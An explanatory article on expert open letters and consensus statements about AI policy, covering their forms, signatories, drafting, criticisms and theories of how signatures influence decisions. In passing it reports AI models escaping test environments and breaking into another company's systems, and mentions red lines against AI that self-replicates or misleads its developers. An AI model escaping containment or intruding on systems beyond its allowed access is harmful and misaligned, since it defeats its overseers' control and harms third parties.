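# Open Letters and Expert Consensus Statements as a Means of Changing AI Policy

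## What expert statements on AI are and what they try to change

A collective expert statement is a letter, declaration, pledge or single sentence that many specialists publicly endorse. AI researchers have published such statements since January 2015, when more than 70 of them called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Later signatories have made stronger demands, including a ban on autonomous weapons, a pause in training the largest AI models, and a prohibition on building machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Signatories usually aim to change what companies build or what governments allow. Some observers credit the statements with changing policy, some think companies and governments ignore them, and some think they do harm.

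Three terms are central to the recent texts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of that work the systems must do. The journalist Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, applies the term to systems that take over "meaningful parts" of it. The AI company Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems but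 had not reached recursive self-improvement. Readers may therefore take a demand to stop recursive self-improvement to cover what companies already do, or only something they have yet to achieve.

### Forms

Six forms are worth keeping apart, because each commits a participant to something different.

An open letter is a published text that many people sign and address to a named party. Signing a long one means endorsing its argument and all of its demands. The best-known AI example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The letter also claimed that labs were in an "out-of-control race" and proposed policies including new regulators, tracking of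 large computing facilities, watermarks and legal liability for harm. A researcher who wanted new regulators but thought a six-month halt pointless could not sign in support of the regulators alone.

Long letters can also be mild. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended only more research on making AI systems do what people want them to do. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed it, as did Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

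A one-sentence statement makes a claim without arguing for it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in 22 words that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no timetable and no instruction to anyone in particular. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, although the pause letter would have applied to their companies. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. A scientist who worries in private learns from the list of signatories that colleagues worry too, and that they now know this about one another.

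A short statement can make a large demand. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from employees of AI companies, demands less. After two paragraphs of context, it asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. As Nolan points out, it does not ask any company to slow down now.

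Declarations from closed meetings have far fewer signatories than mass letters, but the signatories have usually met in person, and the texts can be more technical. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), for example, bring together senior scientists from China and the West. *International AI safety dialogues*, by the think tank IAPS, compares such events to "track II" diplomacy, in which people who do not officially represent their governments talk across a political divide. In Beijing in 2024, the participants issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One of them concerned systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously. Later that year, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that a system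 will not cross such lines. It also suggested that states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

A pledge concerns the signatory's own conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* includes a 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, whose signatories agreed that people should never let a machine decide whether to kill someone. A roboticist who signed it and then accepted a contract to build such a weapon would be breaking their word, whereas someone who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk could go back to work at an AI company without doing so.

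In an expert survey, researchers send a questionnaire to a defined group of specialists, rather than asking for signatures, and report what share of those who answered holds each view. A survey also counts respondents who disagree with the majority, so it can measure the proportion of support among those who answered, which a letter cannot. The 31,810 signatures on the pause letter show that many people backed it, but nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign. Surveys are limited by their response rate, the share of people invited who answer. If those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't, the result will be inaccurate, an error known as nonresponse bias.

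In a commissioned assessment, governments ask experts to review the evidence. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, earlier titled the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Contributors are responsible for summarizing the research, including its uncertainties. At a summit in Seoul, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, quoted the report's conclusion that the future of general-purpose AI is "remarkably uncertain", with very good and very bad outcomes both possible. An open letter with that conclusion would probably not attract 30,000 signatures. The speaker nevertheless used the uncertainty as a reason for international red lines, so an assessment that makes no demand can still be used to support one.

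### Issuers and addressees

Two American non-profits have issued most of the prominent letters and statements. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, describes itself in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) as a think tank with more than 35 full-time staff. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy, and checked the names on its extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

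Academics often publicly present a statement that one of these organisations hosts. For example, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Company employees began organising statements more recently. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list for one such statement from the day of its release, contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, nearly half, while OpenAI employed 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

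Whom a statement addresses depends on its request. The 2015 research letter addressed other researchers, while the pause letter addressed AI labs first and governments second. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was presented to governments during a session of the United Nations General Assembly, and its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), set a deadline of the end of 2026. Former presidents and prime ministers joined AI researchers in another appeal to governments, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). At a Vatican conference in July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty to keep AI from displacing human control over nuclear weapons. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes the resulting Rome Declaration.

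Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* criticize a single company, Anthropic. They say it "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. They published the statement days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) states explicitly.

Expert statements are not always easy to distinguish from public petitions. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2026), led by online video creators, is clearly a petition. Trade unions, religious groups and campaign organisations back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The superintelligence statement began with scientists and public figures, but most of its more than 100,000 signatories must have no special knowledge of AI, and 5,000 of the names come from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

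The statements share some signatories. Bengio signed the 2015 research letter, the pause letter, the extinction sentence, the first IDAIS statement and the Elders' declaration, and he also chairs the commissioned assessment. Ten statements with overlapping signatories are weaker evidence of wide agreement than ten statements from separate groups would be.

### Main statements, 2015–2026

Most signature lists stay open for years, so a total can be far above the number at release. The research letter of January 2015 had just over 70 signatures when *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, announced it, and it now has 11,251. Totals also mix specialists with everyone else. When the weapons letter came out, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others, so about 13 per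 cent were specialists.

Some dates and totals come from other sources. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes the first IDAIS statement to 19 people, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the later meetings. An AFP report in SpaceDaily places the superintelligence statement a month after the red lines call. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) gives the total for the MisAnthropic Statement as of the evening after its release.

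| Date | Issuer | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | 11,251 | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| July 2015 | AI researchers, with the Future of Life Institute | 34,378 | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | 5,720 | Support for the Asilomar AI Principles on AI governance |
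| August 2017 | AI and robotics companies, with the Future of Life Institute | 110 | United Nations action on autonomous weapons |
| 2018 | Future of Life Institute | 5,218 | No delegation to machines of decisions to kill |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 | Six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Several hundred | Global priority for reducing extinction risk from AI |
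| October 2023 | IDAIS, near Oxford | 19 | Global action on AI safety |
| February 2024 | The Elders and the Future of Life Institute | 2,672 | Action by world leaders on existential threats, AI among them |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Meeting participants | Red lines for AI development |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Meeting participants | International coordination and proof of safety from developers |
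| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | 300+ people, 90+ organisations | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Meeting participants | International cooperation on misaligned AI |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 | Conditional prohibition on superintelligence |
| March 2026 | Coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 40+ organisations | AI that stays under human control |
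| March 2026 | The Elders | 16 | Urgent government regulation of AI |
| July 2026 | Nobel laureates' assembly, as Clarke reports | 200+ participants | Treaty on AI in nuclear command; means to halt self-improving AI |
| July 2026 | AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171, later over 1,300 | US support for tools to pace AI development |
| November 2026 | Coalition behind *The MisAnthropic Statement* | About 430 after a day | Rejection of Anthropic's safety claims and bid for power |

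### Outcomes and causes

A statement can affect four things, and each effect needs its own evidence. Public attention shows up in news coverage and internet searches. Opinion is what the public, specialists or officials believe, and polls can track it. Voluntary commitments are company promises that have no legal force, such as a promise to test models before release. Binding rules are enforceable laws, regulations and treaties.

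An expert statement can achieve one aim without achieving others. In its *Statement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute recalled that its pause letter had made headlines around the world, but conceded that it "was not heeded". Legislators could still have adopted the letter's proposals for regulators or audits. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk should be judged differently, because its organisers wanted to open a discussion and did not call for a specific law. The red lines campaigners set themselves one of the hardest goals, an international agreement by a fixed date.

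If a government passes an AI law three months after an open letter, the letter may have caused it, but the timing alone doesn't show that. Officials may have drafted the law before anyone signed, or the same event may have prompted both. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 alarmed the people who signed the pause letter, and it could have alarmed legislators without any letter. Organisers also choose when to publish, and if they time a statement to a decision that is already coming, the decision will follow whether or not anyone in government read the statement.

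Process tracing is a way to test whether a letter changed policy in a single case. An investigator establishes the order of events, examines what decision-makers said and wrote, and considers rival explanations. If the final text of a law predates the letter, the letter can't have shaped it. Political scientists call this a hoop test. A claim must pass it, but passing adds little support, because many other things also came before the decision. A memo in which a minister names the letter as the reason would be a smoking gun, or strong evidence for the claim. The absence of such a memo would be much weaker evidence against it, since officials seldom write down why they changed their minds.

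If Washington agreed to back an international effort of the kind the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want, it would be hard to tell how much the statement had contributed. By Nolan's account, OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Trump administration had already spent two months restricting the release of frontier systems, and the Rome Declaration was twelve days old. Even an official who used the signatories' phrase about tools to "deliberately pace" AI might have got the idea from Anthropic, which had published the same complaint in June. A briefing paper dated before 28 July that already recommended such an effort would count against the employees' influence, and an official's record of being persuaded by them would count for it. If Washington did nothing, the statement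 might still have had an effect, since the signatories might have prevented a looser policy.

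## How a statement is drafted and signed, and why some researchers refuse

The organisers of an expert statement decide what to ask for and write the text. They then approach well-known people in private, check the signatures, pick a release date and usually let others add their names. Nearly all signatories join after the text is finished and can't edit it, so a signature shows that someone found the text acceptable, even if they would have written something different.

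### Choosing what to ask for

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt that included all the key developers and that outsiders could verify. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff described the request as specific and relevant only to "a very small pool of actors". But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that most researchers treat the amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't propose a number. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so a rival could not have been sure whether its own training run exceeded it.

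Two months later, the Center for AI Safety left policy out of its extinction statement. Columbia Journalism Review explains that the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. Someone who favoured licensing AI companies could therefore sign alongside someone who wanted only more safety research. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports another reason for brevity, which the organisers gave in a preamble. They thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text would make it easier.

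The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute did not specify in the text who would judge the consensus, or whether public buy-in means a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. A researcher who expects agreement on safety within five years can sign it as a delay, and one who thinks people will never control such a system can sign it as a permanent ban. It is also unclear when a company starts "developing" superintelligence. If training today's largest models counts, the prohibition would stop work that is already under way.

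Before making its request, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". It also describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why the employees addressed Washington and not their own managers. An employee could agree with all of this and still think the current pace of development was fine.

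Vaguer requests seem to attract a wider range of signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 22-word extinction statement, though none of them had signed the pause letter. But the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, points out that no Meta executives had signed. The pause letter has many times more signatures than the extinction statement, but mainly because anyone could add their name to it, whereas the Center for AI Safety concentrated on academics and public figures.

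When a request is vague, nobody can tell whether a government or company has met it. If a laboratory had trained a larger model in May 2023, it would clearly have ignored the pause letter, but no single act would have shown that a laboratory had ignored the extinction statement. The extinction statement also proposed no policy that an official who fully agreed with it could adopt.

### Writing the text

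The Future of Life Institute says its own staff drafted the pause letter, in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign it. They had no say in the six-month length of the pause or in the letter's wording, including the question of whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Much of the later criticism was about this kind of language.

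At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, participants spend a few days together and discuss the text before they sign it. The first meeting had 19 participants, few enough that one objector could hold up a sentence. The discussion helps explain how they could agree on red lines as specific as Beijing's, which also cover help with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that mislead their developers. A scientist who thought one of these lines unworkable could argue for different wording at the meeting.

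When signatories negotiate the text, each signature is better evidence of what that person accepts. The signatures still reveal little about the wider field, because the organisers choose whom to invite, and 19 people can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Outsiders also don't find out which proposals the group dropped to reach agreement. A mass letter shows that thousands of people found the text acceptable, but not which parts of it they believed.

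### Recruiting signatories and checking names

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute approached top researchers personally and had hundreds of signatures weeks before it published the pause letter. Early signatures help attract reporters and more signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that the main signatories gave the letter "a potential for public impact". He signed even though he thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong.

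Anyone who receives a statement privately can leak it. Someone shared the pause letter on social media before the agreed date, and people added false names to the list. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that these included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Xi's name was an obvious joke, but LeCun's was more damaging because he had signed the institute's research letter in 2015 and was a plausible signatory. The institute then began verifying each new name. On 31 March it assured readers that the signatories "on top of the list" were genuine, which gave a weaker guarantee for the names further down.

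A short list of prominent people is easier to check, as one signatory of the pause letter noted in a comment on the *Statement on AI Extinction*. The commenter added that a list overwhelms readers less with numbers when it sticks to relevant public figures. The extinction statement had more than 350 signatories at release (Goudarzi, 2023), few enough for the organisers to contact individually.

*Pacing the Frontier* raised another difficulty, because some employees wanted to sign without being publicly named. Almost a quarter of those on the first day's list were anonymous. The public list shows only their employers, so readers can't look up what these people work on and have to trust the organisers that each one exists and holds the job. Fear of the employer doesn't fully explain the anonymity. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI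 officially endorsed the statement, yet many of the anonymous signatories work for one of them. They may have worried about future employers or strangers on the internet.

The description "employees of frontier AI companies" also covers more people than it suggests. The organisers put chief scientists and company founders at the top of the list, but *Pacing the Frontier* includes recruiters, sales staff and a content producer further down. A recruiter at Anthropic may well know how worried the engineers are, but the 1,134 employees who signed are not all AI researchers. Some work at organisations not usually counted as frontier developers, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

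Scientists can avoid some of these problems by appealing to an institution from within. On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent an open letter to its president, Paul Nurse, expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and its implications for civilisation. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026) describes mathematicians as urging the academy to declare an emergency. Anyone can check these names against the society's register, and Nurse has a reason to listen to its members. If the society did declare an emergency, the claim would come from a national academy rather than 42 individuals. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the following day, but signatures from outside the society don't show what its fellows think.

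### Release dates and changing totals

The date on a statement may be earlier than the day the public first saw it. The institute's website dates the pause letter to 22 March 2023, but a press release carried by AAP (2023), the Australian news agency, announced a question-and-answer session for journalists on 29 March. The website dates the Superintelligence Statement to 22 September 2025, about a month before its release. The institute doesn't explain these dates, but it may count from the day it started showing a text to early signatories. The gap matters when tracing a statement's influence, because a minister who acted on 25 March 2023 might have seen a private copy of the pause letter but could not have been responding to press coverage of it on the 29th.

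*Pacing the Frontier* kept its list open after release, so the number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171 a day later. Clark later put it at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*. The first day's total consisted of 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, so subtracting 867 from a later total would not reliably give the number of anonymous signatories.

A letter's signature count can also fall. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the pause letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, yet the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The larger number probably measures how many people filled in a form. Removing duplicates and unverifiable names would produce such a drop, though the institute may have had other reasons.

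Organisers also write the press release, and signatories don't necessarily approve it. The Center for AI Safety headed its announcement "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which implied that the signatories thought the two risks were similar in size. They had endorsed only the view that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a priority alongside other risks such as nuclear war. A scientist could consistently hold that view while believing that AI is far less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone.

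### What signatories wanted

The best evidence on why people signed the pause letter comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who were computer science students at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed. The students spoke with 21 of them, and the others filled in questionnaires.

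Almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec spoke to had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. They don't give an exact count, but say that none had strong confidence that a pause was realistic. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one, and did not even want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

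Several interviewees wanted a pause, whether or not they expected one. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, a software researcher who feared extinction, thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. Most of the others treated the call for a pause as a way to send another message. They hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act, or get the public to notice. Joe Kwon, who studied how to make models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with attention to the risks and proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought regulators would make a difference, not a thousand signatures.

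The sample is small, and about three-quarters of the people emailed didn't contribute. Those who replied may have had more complicated views than those who didn't, because someone who agreed with every word has less to explain. The students also contacted early signatories, many of whom the institute had recruited personally, and members of the public who signed later may have taken the request more literally. But the interviews do show that not every expert who signed was endorsing a six-month halt, even though the letter specifically asked for one.

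The comments that signatories left on the *Pacing the Frontier* site are a rough substitute for interviews. There were 70 on the first day, from about one signatory in sixteen. Several commenters wanted to prepare before a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and thought it might never be needed, but argued that governments couldn't safely invent it in the middle of an emergency. Others valued the list of signatories. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, argued that people in China, the United States and the various companies can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down.

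Some commenters described their own workplaces, which the outside experts who signed the pause letter mostly couldn't do. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of the team's work every month, and that this had significantly sped up progress. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely.

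The commenters disagreed sharply about what should happen next. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, whereas Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Grace Atwood, another Anthropic employee, wrote that slowing down means moving more effort into safety, not doing research more slowly. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the "ability to deliberately pace" AI development means. If the US government did start building tools for pacing AI development, these people would probably disagree as soon as someone drafted a rule about when to use them.

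### The case against signing

The best-known refusal came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose work the pause letter cited in support of an argument they rejected. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper, covers the ethical problems of large language models. The institute listed it first among the sources for the letter's opening claim, that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

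They objected to whom the letter held responsible. The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. If a company uses a biased system to screen job applicants, the company is responsible for the harm, and talk of uncontrollable digital minds makes that harder to see. The researchers wanted rules on transparency and accountability, and rules against exploitative labour practices. A halt to training larger models would not help the rejected applicants, and the institute behind the letter confirmed that its pause would not affect systems already on the market.

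They also thought the letter advertised the products it warned about. Fortune (2023) reported Bender's view that it fed the hype around AI while claiming to point out dangers. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the joint reply, in which the four agreed with several recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". A researcher quoted by Murray, in an article for the University of California, worried that companies were deploying models in critical applications because the models seemed reliable, while the letter focused on a different danger.

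The Future of Life Institute answered that it cared about both kinds of harm. It listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among the existing harms, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. On hype, it said it assumed that AI could match the best humans at almost any task sooner than many expected, and admitted that it might be wrong. Three years on, the "human-competitive" description looks much less like hype. Clark reports, for example, that OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The argument about responsibility still holds, because a company that deploys a very capable system is still responsible for how it uses that system.

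Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed shared the critics' priorities. Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger", and others spoke of scams, political manipulation and lost jobs. This helps the institute's case, because it shows that people who cared about present harms could still sign the letter. But it also means that the institute published a text about runaway digital minds with the signatures of people who were mainly worried about something else, which is close to what the four authors complained about. Experiments are needed to test whether warnings of extinction draw public attention away from present harms.

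Other critics suspected the signatories' motives. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a limit at GPT-4 would hold OpenAI in place while other companies, including many that employed signatories, caught up. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms. He launched a competitor, xAI, later in 2023. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI".

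The institute said six months was too short for others to catch up, though it was answering a question about rival countries. It also suspected that the leading laboratories would welcome a pause and kept going only because of competitive pressure. The charge of self-interest fits Musk better than it fits Vardi or Andrew Barto, a retired professor of computer science, neither of whom had a competing model to sell.

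When staff at the leading companies sign, some people suspect them of wanting rules that favour those companies. A large company can afford audits, licences and lawyers that might put a start-up out of business, and a coordinated slowdown could preserve the existing ranking. Officials who wanted to build tools for pacing AI would probably have to consult Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. Those companies would then help design the limits on themselves and their competitors.

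Some signatories had the same concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI, and signed in the hope that early work would lead to better proposals. Clark, a signatory and co-founder of Anthropic, defends the statement as a step towards solving a collective action problem in which each company might prefer a slower race but none can slow it alone. A company can have both that reason and the commercial one. Readers can't tell from the list of names which matters more, but they might be able to tell from draft rules. A proposal that exempted the largest companies from inspection, for instance, would support the critics.

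Another objection to the pause letter was practical. A critic quoted by Fortune saw no realistic way to carry out a moratorium without government enforcement, and thought that governments pausing technologies they don't understand would be "awful innovation policy". The institute had accepted the need for government enforcement in the letter itself, where it asked governments to step in if companies didn't pause quickly. The disagreement was over whether government intervention would do more good than harm.

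Yann LeCun most recently declined to sign a letter that made a narrower request. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined Bengio and about 400 scientists from 34 countries in an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026), the signatories asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks. LeCun argued that the recent escapes of AI models from test environments came from engineering failures, not from any existential risk.

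This is a serious reason to decline, because a developer whose test environment leaks can build a better one, as software companies do after other security failures. A scientist who signs a letter headed by Hinton and Bengio, both known for warning about extinction, may also seem to endorse that larger fear. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, rejected the request for a different reason, saying the AI Act already dealt with the risk.

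The signatories answered that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made only voluntary safety commitments, with no formal enforcement. LeCun's diagnosis doesn't contradict this. Regulators in other industries use containment standards and incident registers to deal with engineering failures, and someone can want them for AI without believing that it threatens human survival. Winfield, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that rushed AI development was "just bad engineering" and cited aviation as an industry that regulation had made both safe and innovative.

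## Why a signature could change a decision: theories of information, cost and coordination

An official who reads an expert statement might learn that many informed people have reached the same view, or that particular people hold a view strongly enough to take a risk for it. The statement could also change what the signatories do, if each was waiting for the others. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have modeled all these effects, though real letters only partly meet the models' conditions.

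### Pooling many judgements

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority vote can be much more reliable than any one voter. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each expert has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the correct one. The majority of three experts will be right about 65 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and the majority of 101 about 98 per cent. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 per cent.

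The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out two assumptions behind this result, the jury theorem. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and voters must be right or wrong independently of each other. If each expert had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 experts would be right about 2 per cent of the time, and a larger group would be right even less often. AI researchers may be good judges of whether a model can write software but poor judges of whether a far more capable one would stay under human control, because they have had little opportunity to check such forecasts against results.

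Condorcet also assumed that everyone votes, but a letter records only the votes in favour. If organisers open the list to less knowledgeable people, the extra names can make the group's judgement less reliable.

The assumption of independence causes the most trouble. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Jurors may all hear the same lying witness, and AI researchers read the same papers, test the same models and learn the same methods. The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which shared evidence is sometimes misleading. If it misleads people 20 per cent of the time, even a huge group of experts will be wrong a fifth of the time.

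Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra experts. Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same quantity, such as the chance of a disaster, that each estimate has error variance *v*, and that any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has error variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates would be equally precise, and this is the group's effective number. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand experts' estimates is only as precise as the average of about ten independent ones (1,000/100.9).

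| Experts | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 99.7 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

However many people sign a letter, they count as at most 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains this limit by splitting a group's error into two parts. The part due to individual mistakes shrinks as experts join, while the part due to correlation stays the same. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

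The figure of 0.1 is an illustration, since there is no good measurement of the correlation between AI researchers' errors. The correlation can't be inferred from their agreement, because experts who are all correct will also agree. The formula applies to averages of estimates, and a majority vote on a yes-or-no question behaves somewhat differently.

Organisers who want to persuade a careful official should therefore look for signatories with different evidence. Suppose a letter already has a thousand signatories whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. Another 29,000 people from the same background would add less than 0.1 to the effective number. Ten people whose errors were unrelated to the first group's, but had the same correlation among themselves, would add about five. This is a reason to value the meetings between Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI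 Safety more than their small size would suggest, although many of the participants share the same training. Participants who exchange evidence become better informed, but their judgements also become more alike, so 19 people who have talked for three days are closer to a single well-informed adviser than to 19 separate ones.

### What a signature reveals about the person

The calculations so far assume that experts report what they believe, but someone who wants strict regulation has a reason to overstate the danger. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, Wolitzky (2024) explains that any such exchange can end in "babbling", where the listener ignores the message and the speaker has no reason to make it informative. If the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the facts are, babbling is the only possible outcome.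 An official learns nothing from a campaign group's demand for a pause if the official thinks the group would make it regardless of the evidence.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker's and a listener's aims partly agree, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The speaker can convey more information when their preferences are closer.

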